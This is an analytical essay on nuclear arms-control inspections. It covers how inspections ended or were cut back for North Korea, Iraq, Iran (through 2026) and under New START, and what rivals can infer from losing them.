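Article X of the NPT, as printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, allows a state to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The state must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are. North Korea argued that it had to give only one more day's notice, because it had suspended its first notice in 1993 with one day left. The treaty has no rule on whether a state can suspend a notice and resume it ten years later, and its members have never agreed on an answer.

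The drafters of the NPT deliberately gave the Security Council a role in withdrawals. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, trace most of the withdrawal clause to the 1963 test ban treaty, which required a state to notify only the other members. During the NPT negotiations, Brazil objected that involving the Council would restrict the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed that it would, but defended the change because the Council was responsible for international peace. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it if it threatens the peace.

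That power has little effect unless the Council's permanent members want to use it. In 1993 the Council only asked North Korea to admit inspectors, because China opposed demanding that it stay in the treaty. China blocked action again in 2003 and hosted negotiations instead. The Council took up the matter on 9 April and expressed "concern", one day before North Korea's withdrawal would have taken effect even if it had been required to give a new three-month notice.

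Bunn and Rhinelander wanted the Council to announce that it would examine every future withdrawal. Germany proposed that a state already in breach of the NPT should have no right to leave, and France proposed that a departing state should return nuclear material and equipment it had received as a member. Such rules would have had a limited effect on North Korea, which built its reactor from a published British design and probably fuelled it with its own uranium.

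North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, almost four years after it expelled the inspectors. They returned in July 2007 under a new agreement and sealed Yongbyon again. In September 2008 North Korea had them remove the seals from the plutonium plant, and in April 2009 it ended all cooperation. It tested a second bomb the following month. Both times, the seals came off the plutonium plant before the inspectors left, so their removal gave the earlier warning.

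### Why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea

If the United States had decided which country to attack based on inspectors' access, it would have attacked North Korea rather than Iraq. The simplest explanation for its choice is that it expected a war with Iraq to be less destructive. North Korea could devastate South Korea with conventional weapons, as Perry had feared in 1994, and American intelligence believed it might already have one or two nuclear bombs. Iraq's army was weakened, and American and British aircraft had been attacking its air defences since the strikes of December 1998. A war in Korea would also have required South Korea's support, whereas the United States could invade Iraq over the objections of France, Russia and China.

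The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue on the blog Duck of Minerva that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, which the United States thought would quickly shift the balance of power. By this reasoning, a state is in most danger when a rival suspects it of working on a bomb it does not yet have. Iraq seemed to be in that position in 2003, while it was probably too late to prevent a North Korean bomb by force without unacceptable harm.

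Inspections ought to help in such a situation. According to another post on Duck of Minerva, they close off the cheapest places to build weapons, which makes a promise not to build them easier to believe. But Saddam had broken his promises for a decade and suffered only occasional air strikes, so he may have seen little need to be open until it was too late.

It is also unclear whether openness would have saved Saddam. Pauly finds in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) that he had no weapons programme left to give up by the time he readmitted inspectors. In the chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Pauly puts much of the blame on the United States, which could not convince Baghdad that it would reward good behaviour. Baghdad had reason for doubt, because Clinton had called for a new Iraqi government in 1998. If the United States wanted Saddam gone in any case, full disclosure would only have shown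 that an attack was safe.

Historians still disagree about how much the weapons mattered in the decision to invade. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and the other that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the first school is right, a few more months of inspections might have prevented the war, provided that American leaders believed the results. If the second is right, no finding by Blix would have prevented it.

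In April 2003, North Korea's foreign ministry said the war in Iraq showed that disarming through inspections led to war instead of preventing it. The claim suited North Korea, which had expelled inspectors before the invasion and had deterred an American attack in 1994 without a proven bomb. But other governments could see that Iraq had let inspectors in and destroyed missiles on their orders, and the United States had invaded anyway.

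## Iran: inspections cut back in stages, then lost in war

From 2021 Iran reduced inspectors' access in steps, mostly in response to sanctions and criticism, but it let them keep visiting its main nuclear sites. It never expelled them outright, whereas North Korea did so before leaving the NPT. Inspectors were still in Iran in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites. Since then the IAEA has been unable to find out what happened to a stock of uranium that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

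### What the 2015 deal opened up

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep only a small stock of it, in return for relief from sanctions.

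Iran already had to let the IAEA inspect the nuclear material and facilities it declared, under an agreement in force since 1974. The 2015 deal added the Additional Protocol, a set of rules that let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. The deal also required Iran to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one, while an older rule had let it wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors could also monitor uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuges. Monitoring the workshops made it hard to equip a secret enrichment plant, which would need centrifuges. MIRI's plan to track AI chips from the factory relies on the same reasoning.

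Inspectors used the extra access to investigate suspicious sites. Iran agreed in August 2020 to admit them to two such sites, and they soon took samples at the first, according to Crisis Group, which studies conflicts. Inspectors found traces of uranium at several places that Iran had not declared. The dispute over those traces was still unsettled in September 2026, when the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council because of it, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

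### Access as a bargaining tool

President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran first responded by breaking the limits on enrichment, beginning in 2019, in full view of the inspectors. It did not start to cut their access until almost three years after the American withdrawal.

| Date | Change | What inspectors lost | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Iran ends the extra access | Visits to undeclared sites, early notice of new plants, counts of new centrifuges | US sanctions and the killing of a leading nuclear scientist |
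| June 2022 | Iran removes 27 cameras | Recordings of centrifuge production, among other things | A critical resolution by the IAEA's board |
| September 2023 | Iran bars several experienced inspectors | Expertise | A critical statement by Western governments |
| June 2025 | The IAEA stops work and decides to withdraw its staff | All access | Israeli and US air strikes |
| July 2025 | Iran suspends cooperation by law | The prospect of an early return | The same strikes |
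| November 2025 | Iran cancels an agreement on resuming inspections | Agreed procedures for the bombed sites | Another board resolution |
| February 2026 | The IAEA stops work again | The undamaged sites it had regained | New US and Israeli strikes |

In December 2020, days after assassins killed the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament ordered the government to end the extra access unless sanctions relief came within about two months. No relief came, and Iran made this first cut in February 2021. The IAEA has been unable to count Iran's centrifuges ever since. By November 2021, inspectors had become less able to detect whether Iran was moving equipment or material to undeclared sites, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021).

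At first Iran made this cut look reversible. It left cameras running in the workshops and kept the recordings, which it offered to hand over once sanctions were lifted. In September 2021 Western governments dropped a planned resolution against Iran because it had agreed to extend some monitoring and had invited Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, to Tehran. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* shows that Grossi was still waiting to make the trip more than two months later.

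A state in Iran's position benefits from cutting access gradually, because each step puts pressure on the other side without giving it an obvious reason to attack, and leaves further cuts to threaten. Iran first cut measures from the 2015 deal and kept the basic inspections that the NPT requires, so it could say it was only suspending extra commitments. The IAEA disputes that claim for the rule on reporting new nuclear facilities, which Iran had accepted in 2003 and could change only with the agency's agreement.

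The weakness of the method is that restoring access does not fill the gap left by months without monitoring. Iran's opponents could also read every cut as an attempt to hide something. In April 2021, two months after the first cut, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, which no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has done. The parliamentary deadline and the timing of the later cuts suggest that Iran was mainly bargaining, but a government planning a secret enrichment plant would also have wanted to stop inspectors from counting centrifuges.

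### How quickly Iran could have made bomb material

Breakout time usually means the time a nuclear programme would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration put Iran's at two to three months before the 2015 deal and at least a year under it. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that it had fallen to about 12 days. Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks in July 2024. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) reported that Iran's capacity was still growing that November. Turning the material into a working weapon would have taken longer, and in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building one.

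Breakout time fell because Iran had more centrifuges and more highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 140 kilograms of other isotopes for every kilogram of uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, only two-thirds of a kilogram of those isotopes is left, and at 90%, the level typically used in bombs, about a ninth. Centrifuges have therefore removed more than 99% of the material they need to remove for a bomb by the time uranium reaches 60%.

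Losing inspectors made a timely warning less certain, though it did not shorten breakout time. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). That was soon enough when breakout took a year. With a breakout time of 12 days, Iran could in principle have enriched enough uranium for a bomb between two monthly checks, although inspectors visited its enrichment plants more often than that. The breakout estimates also assumed that Iran had no secret plant, and after 2021 inspectors had less evidence for that assumption.

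The June 2025 strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. They left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to a think tank quoted in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). That judgement does not cover centrifuges that Iran may have kept elsewhere. Inspectors don't know how many of those exist or whether Iran can reach its uranium, and any breakout estimate now would depend on both.

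### Bombed while inspectors were still there

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The underlying suspicions were much older. The agency had investigated Iran's secret nuclear work from 2002, pausing while the 2015 deal was in effect (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*).

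On the day of the vote, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. The inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June.

IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) sets out the sequence of events. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed the law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the last inspectors left two days later. The IAEA had ended the inspections itself, as the United Nations did in Iraq, and Iran then kept the inspectors from returning. Iran's suspension came after the attacks, so it cannot have caused them.

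The earlier cuts might have contributed to the attack, since a government that cannot count a rival's centrifuges has more reason to fear a hidden plant. But inspectors could still see the most dangerous material. In November 2024, Grossi said in a statement published by the IAEA (2024) that the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz were under regular inspection. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the attack began, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. The remaining 8 kilograms is about a fifth of what one bomb would require.

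When Israel attacked, inspectors could measure almost all of Iran's enriched uranium stock. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, long before the board's vote. The inspectors' reports of a growing stock probably alarmed Israel more than the missing cameras did.

### Access regained and lost again

In late August 2025 inspectors returned to Bushehr, a nuclear power station that the June strikes had not damaged. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Inspectors made ten visits to undamaged facilities in October and November but could not enter any of the bombed ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the IAEA reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement.

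On 20 November the board passed a resolution asking Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, and Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation. This looked like the bargaining of earlier years, and Iran again stopped short of a complete break. By the end of February 2026 it had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power station with no nuclear material.

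Grossi attended indirect negotiations between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and experts were due to meet in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped work for a second time.

Inspectors returned to Bushehr in early June. That month the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi said that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)). But two days earlier an Iranian spokesman had denied that Iran had made any new commitments, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026).

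The inspections did not happen. In September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any resolution. Grossi asked for immediate access at a Council meeting in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but Iran still did not grant it.

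### Eighteen months without a count

In December 2026 the IAEA has access to one nuclear site in Iran. Grossi told the board in November that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the last quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Bushehr accounts for three of the 22 facilities Iran has declared, and none of the three enriches uranium. On 7 December the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

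The agency says it cannot establish the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. In a November report quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful uses. The agency lacks the evidence to tell whether any was diverted. It also does not know exactly where the new enrichment plant at Isfahan is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

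Estimates of how much highly enriched uranium survived the bombing vary. In February the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. In September, Radio Farda's *شورای حکام آژانس پرونده هسته‌ای ایران را به شورای امنیت سازمان ملل* gave the agency's estimate as more than 200 kilograms, in tunnels at Isfahan and at Natanz. By the IAEA's measure, 200 kilograms would be enough for four or five bombs if enriched further, and the full 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten.

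The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", which The Korea Times (2026) explains as losing track of material after too long without oversight. Inspectors do not weigh every container on every visit. They measure material once, seal it or put it under a camera, and then keep a running account:

expected stock = last verified stock + production − use and losses.

As long as the seals are unbroken and the recordings have no gaps, inspectors can trust the left side of the equation without measuring everything again. After a gap, they still know the size of the last verified stock, but they have to rely on Iran for the rest.

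Suppose inspectors returned and found 300 of Iran's 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the Isfahan tunnels. The other 141 kilograms, enough for about three bombs, might be under rubble at another site or in a hidden store. Iran could say that the bombing had scattered it, and inspectors would have to look for contamination in collapsed halls to test the claim. Iraq had similar trouble accounting for the weapons it destroyed in 1991 with no inspectors watching.

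Even if inspectors found all 440.9 kilograms, they could not rule out that Iran had enriched more during the gap. To do so, they would need to know how many centrifuges Iran had made, and they have not been able to count those since February 2021. Comparing Iran's records with samples, satellite images and the amount of raw uranium consumed would reduce the uncertainty, but Iran would have written the records itself, and no later measurement can replace the missing camera footage.

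### Why inspectors have not returned

Iranian officials have given several reasons for keeping inspectors out. When Iran suspended cooperation in 2025, it cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In August 2026, its nuclear chief wanted an approved procedure for wartime inspections (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In September, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. By late November, the nuclear chief was ruling out inspections under threat or while the agency refused to condemn the strikes (Press TV, *Iran’s nuclear chief*, 2026).

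Iran also argues that information from inspectors could reach the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, and help it plan attacks. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026), Iran pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The reward is a reason for concern, though it isn't evidence that the agency has leaked anything. But the hidden antennas in Iraq showed that states can use inspections to gather such information without the inspectorate's agreement.

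The IAEA accepts part of Iran's account. Grossi told the board that the June attacks had led to an "inevitable suspension" of inspections (IAEA, 2025). On the first day of the bombing, he had said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, though Iran wants an explicit condemnation of the attackers. But the agency holds that Iran's safeguards obligations still apply, and in February it told Iran that cooperation could not depend on an end to "perceived threats". In November it proposed returning in small steps.

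Britain, France, Germany and the United States accuse Iran of stonewalling. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they acknowledge that safety concerns affected inspections, but say that no technical or safety reason now prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

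Najafi is right about how the inspections stopped in both June 2025 and February 2026. The attacks do not explain everything Iran has done since, however. Damage might keep inspectors out of a bombed plant, but it does not prevent Iran from reporting on its uranium, as its safeguards agreement requires. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, which would not have required anyone to enter a damaged site, and Iran did not agree.

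Fear of another attack explains these refusals better than damage does. If a report on the uranium's location leaked, an attacker could use it to choose targets. Iraq had a similar reason to resist inspectors in the 1990s, and so would a state that expected strikes on its data centres. Pezeshkian's offer suggests that Iran is also bargaining again, and access is worth more to the other side now that nobody can account for the uranium.

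A government that had decided to build a bomb would behave much the same way, and outside evidence has not settled the question. Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium before the war. The vehicles could have been moving the uranium, protecting it from another attack or clearing debris. The IAEA asked to look inside, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked.

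## New START: inspections stop, then the treaty expires

The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's nuclear bases because of the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas inspections in Iran stopped because of air strikes. The two countries agreed to pause their inspections in March 2020 and never resumed them. New START, the treaty that provided for the inspections, expired on 5 February 2026, fifteen years after it took effect.

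The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, most of them mounted on long-range missiles. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead. The treaty also capped deployed missiles and bombers at a combined 700, and launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800.

### How the checks fitted together

Every six months the two governments exchanged data on their forces, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between these exchanges they notified each other when a missile moved or changed status, for example when a submarine went into long-term maintenance and its warheads were no longer counted. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and could share measurements from up to five missile launches a year.

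New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). START I had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that inspectors under the new treaty could gather in one visit information that had sometimes required two. Both countries used all 18 inspections in the first year.

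These checks depended on one another. The data gave inspectors claims to test, the notifications kept those claims up to date, and the chance of an inspection discouraged both sides from making false ones.

### Counting warheads without seeing them

A long-range missile can carry several warheads, each inside a re-entry vehicle that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. Neither country wanted the other to study these vehicles, so the treaty let inspectors count them without seeing their design.

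At a base, the host declared how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile carried before the inspectors chose one missile to check. If it was in a silo, they used a satellite navigation receiver to confirm that their escorts had taken them to the right one. The host supplied the receiver, but the inspectors could test it beforehand at known locations and seal it for the journey. They then looked at the front of the missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the re-entry vehicles, but their number had to be evident.

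The host might say that one of the covered objects was not a warhead. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* let it prove this with a neutron detector, since nuclear warheads emit neutrons. The escorts could take the object off the missile out of the inspectors' sight, while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits so that nobody could swap it for another. The escorts measured the background radiation twice, at least 50 metres from the missile, and then measured the object twice. The object passed as non-nuclear if its average count was no higher than

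B + 4√B,

where B is the average background count. With a background of 100, for example, the limit was 140. Radiation counts vary at random, and this margin is about four standard deviations, so a harmless object would exceed it by chance only a few times in 100,000. The inspectors never had to measure a warhead. Cankaya's system for data centres would likewise give the inspecting side an answer without the secrets behind it.

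Ten such inspections covered only ten missiles a year. They could expose a sizeable fraud, but would probably have missed a handful of extra warheads. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 540 deployed missiles and bombers. If it had hidden one extra warhead on every tenth missile, or roughly 50 warheads (about 3% of the limit), ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one false declaration (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and twenty checks over two years would have had an 88% chance.

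### From a shared pause to a refusal

Neither side sent inspectors for more than two years. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and from June the United States was ready to admit Russian inspectors again. In August the United States notified Russia of a planned inspection. Russia responded by invoking a rarely used clause to "temporarily" exempt all its facilities (Korda 2023, *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*).

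Russia complained that sanctions and travel restrictions put its inspectors at a disadvantage. American officials replied that the sanctions did not prevent Russians from inspecting American bases, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. The two sides were due to discuss the dispute in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting the day before (Bugos 2022, *Russia Delays Meeting on New START*).

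In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in violation of the treaty. Russia's ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, replied that arms control could not progress while Washington sought Russia's "strategic defeat". In February President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, his conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks. Russia said it would still respect the limits on weapons.

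No inspectors had been in Russia since the pandemic began, so none had to leave when it refused the inspection in August 2022 or when it suspended the treaty six months later. North Korea had cut seals and Iran had removed cameras, but Russia's decisions changed nothing that an observer at one of its missile bases would have noticed. By refusing to resume inspections, Russia turned a pause agreed for health reasons into a political act. The larger practical loss came with the suspension, when Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, which had continued through the pandemic and the first year of the war.

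The United States called the suspension legally invalid because Russia had based it on an alleged American breach, which Washington denied. It then reduced its own cooperation in steps that the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes as proportionate and reversible. It withheld its data in March, and in June it stopped most notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. But in May it published its total of 1,419 deployed warheads, and it kept sending notices of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989. It offered to restore full cooperation if Russia did the same, but Russia did not.

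### What satellites could not replace

According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), each country could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers by its own means with fairly high confidence. Confidence in warhead counts was likely to fade, however, because satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose.

The State Department's yearly reports to Congress show how much difference this made. *Trust Without Verification* (Schneider, 2022) quotes the report from early 2022, which still certified Russian compliance. Air & Space Forces Magazine summarises the next report, and *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2024) summarises the one after that. The last row of the table comes from the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

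| Year covered | What Russia still provided | Certified as compliant? | Conclusion about the warhead limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Data and notifications | Yes | Russia complied |
| 2022 | Data and notifications | No | Probably below the limit at the end of the year; any earlier excess was not militarily significant |
| 2023 | Neither after February | No | Probably did not exceed the limit, but the United States could not verify this |
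| 2024 | Neither | No | No large-scale excess, but Russia may have gone slightly over at times |

The United States had no inspectors in Russia in 2021 either, yet it certified compliance. The lack of inspections became a violation only when Russia refused to resume them. Confidence then fell unevenly. The conclusion for 2023 was slightly more reassuring than the one for 2022, and the clearest drop came in the report on 2024, by which time the last Russian data were more than two years old.

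Russia's closeness to the limit made the problem worse. Its September 2022 declaration listed 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum and 75 more than its previous declaration. These totals rise and fall as missiles and submarines go in and out of maintenance, so an ordinary fluctuation could have taken Russia over the limit. The public part of the report on 2024 cites how close Russia was to the limit and the lack of information, but it doesn't mention any sighting of additional warheads.

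The State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits, and concluded that the violations did not threaten American security. It conceded that inspections would not have removed all doubt about the exact number. Satellites and other intelligence were therefore a fair substitute for inspections in detecting a large build-up, but a poor one in enforcing a precise limit.

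The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) called the official reassurance "little more than wishful thinking" and argued that the treaty's checks had been weak from the start. It quoted Paula DeSutter, a former head of verification at the State Department, who rated the treaty's verifiability as "very, very low". Baker, by contrast, found no known major failure of the New START system up to 2023. That record is encouraging, though it cannot include undetected cheating. The sceptics have a stronger case about small violations than about large ones, since even full inspections sampled only ten missiles a year.

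### After the limits ended

Russia had promised to respect the limits only until the treaty expired. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did too. Trump said in October that this sounded "like a good idea", but told The New York Times in January that if the treaty expired, "We'll just do a better agreement", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Some in Congress also saw little reason to keep the treaty. Mast (2026), who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the secretary of state that Russia had "repeatedly and blatantly" violated it.

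The two countries may have had an informal understanding when the treaty expired. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said later in February that he knew of no such agreement (Antiwar.com, *State Department Official*). Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits if the United States did.

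Six months later the two governments still had no formal limits. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

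*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Putin, Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. Agreeing on that aim does not limit any weapons or bring inspectors back.

### Protest or preparation?

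The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) argues that the suspension "merely confirmed what was already Russian policy", since Russia had been blocking inspections for six months. The sequence of events suggests the policy was mainly a protest over Ukraine. Russia refused inspectors after the United States began arming Ukraine, and Putin's first condition for returning was an end to that support. American intelligence saw no large Russian build-up over the next two years.

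Russia was probably also bargaining. The Heritage Foundation's *The Russians Aren’t Complying With the New START Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* suggests that threatening the treaty could give the Kremlin leverage over American and NATO decisions. Russia had fairly little to lose by making this threat. It gave up its right to inspect American bases, but it had not tried to use that right since February 2020, and it could still watch American missiles from space.

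Russia's promise to respect the limits is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because the United States could not check whether Russia kept to the warhead limit. A government that planned to add a few dozen warheads in secret might have made the same promise. The American assessments are better evidence, but they became less certain shortly before the treaty ended, when an increase would have mattered most.

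Those who see the suspension as a serious step towards an arms race can point to its effects, whatever Russia intended. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that without shared data or a regular forum for disputes, each side is more likely to plan for the worst. Korda estimated in 2023 that both countries' deployed arsenals could double if the limits ended. The quickest way to expand is to take warheads out of storage and put them on existing missiles, and satellites are worst at measuring that change. Moving hundreds of warheads would probably leave traces, but a rival might not be able to tell how many had moved.

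The protest also used up time that the two countries needed to negotiate a successor. In 2023 the United States proposed talks without preconditions. Flatoff and Kimball report that Russia called the idea "completely inappropriate" in December, citing Ukraine and NATO. By the time Putin offered to extend the limits, the United States had gone more than five years without an inspection and two and a half without Russian data. If it had accepted, it would have been relying on a warhead limit that it could not verify and that it thought Russia might already have exceeded.

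The evidence suggests that Russia's motive in 2022 and 2023 was more likely protest than preparation for a build-up. But a government can damage arms control without planning to build more weapons, and the loss of inspections left both countries less able to show restraint later. It is still unclear whether an arms race has begun. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said the United States was ready to load more warheads onto its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. He also acknowledged, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026), that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its number of warheads.

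## What a rival can infer when inspections end

American officials could conclude that Russia refused inspectors mainly as a protest and still worry about the warheads they could no longer count. Warnings that lost inspections lead to escalation, like the one about New START in The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation*, can rest on either thought. The claim that ending inspections signals escalation needs three premises:

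1. The host chose to end the inspections.
2. A host that plans a breakout is much more likely to make that choice than a host that does not.
3. A rival that suspects a breakout will arm or attack.

### Testing the premises

The host often isn't the one who ends inspections. The United Nations pulled its inspectors out of Iraq in 1998 and 2003, and the IAEA stopped work in Iran when the bombing began in June 2025. The United States and Russia paused their inspections together in 2020. When the inspecting side leaves, its departure is better evidence of its own plans, or its allies' plans, than of the host's. The 2003 withdrawal from Baghdad, for example, was a sign that Washington was about to go to war.

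When hosts chose to end or limit inspections, their motives varied. North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested a bomb less than four years later, which fits the argument. Iraq kept inspectors out from 1998 to 2002 although it had no stockpiles to hide. Iran's cuts to inspections from 2021 mostly followed sanctions and criticism. American intelligence saw no large Russian build-up after Russia suspended New START. A host may want to hide a weapon, but it may also fear spies, want to protest or hope to be paid for letting the inspectors back in.

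The link between suspicion and attack is just as inconsistent. Iraq's ban on inspections in 1998 led the United States and Britain to prepare air strikes. But the United States did not attack after North Korea expelled inspectors, and it responded to Russia's suspension of New START by withholding its own data. Israel and the United States bombed Iran while inspectors were still working there.

Statistical research suggests that rivals care more about who the host is than about whether it admits inspectors. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked or seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. States did so more often when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. According to Good Authority's account of the research, a history of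 violent conflict between the two states is typically necessary, and most attacks came during ongoing wars. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation did not hold attackers back. North Korea looks like an exception, since Perry decided against bombing Yongbyon in 1994 because he feared retaliation.

### Signal, loss of sight and clock

The argument does better once its three effects are separated:

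- **The signal** is what the end of inspections reveals about the host's intentions.
- **The loss of sight** is what the rival no longer knows and therefore has to plan for.
- **The clock** is how far a breakout could get before anyone noticed.

When inspections end, a rival loses sight of the host's weapons, whether a dictator expelled the inspectors or a disease outbreak forced them to leave. The reason affects only what the end of inspections signals.

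Iraq shows how much harm the loss of inspections can do even when there is nothing to find. American estimates of its weapons grew more alarming during the four years without inspectors. One possible reason, the Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2004, is that analysts assumed Iraqi production would keep growing whatever inspectors had done. It judged that before 2002 analysts had been broadly right about Iraq's nuclear weapons and missiles but had overestimated its chemical and biological weapons.

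Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, use a formal model to explain why such uncertainty can lead to war. If a rival can see every decision to invest in weapons, the threat of attack deters the investment and peace holds. If it can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons only once it has them. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and the state it attacks may not have armed at all.

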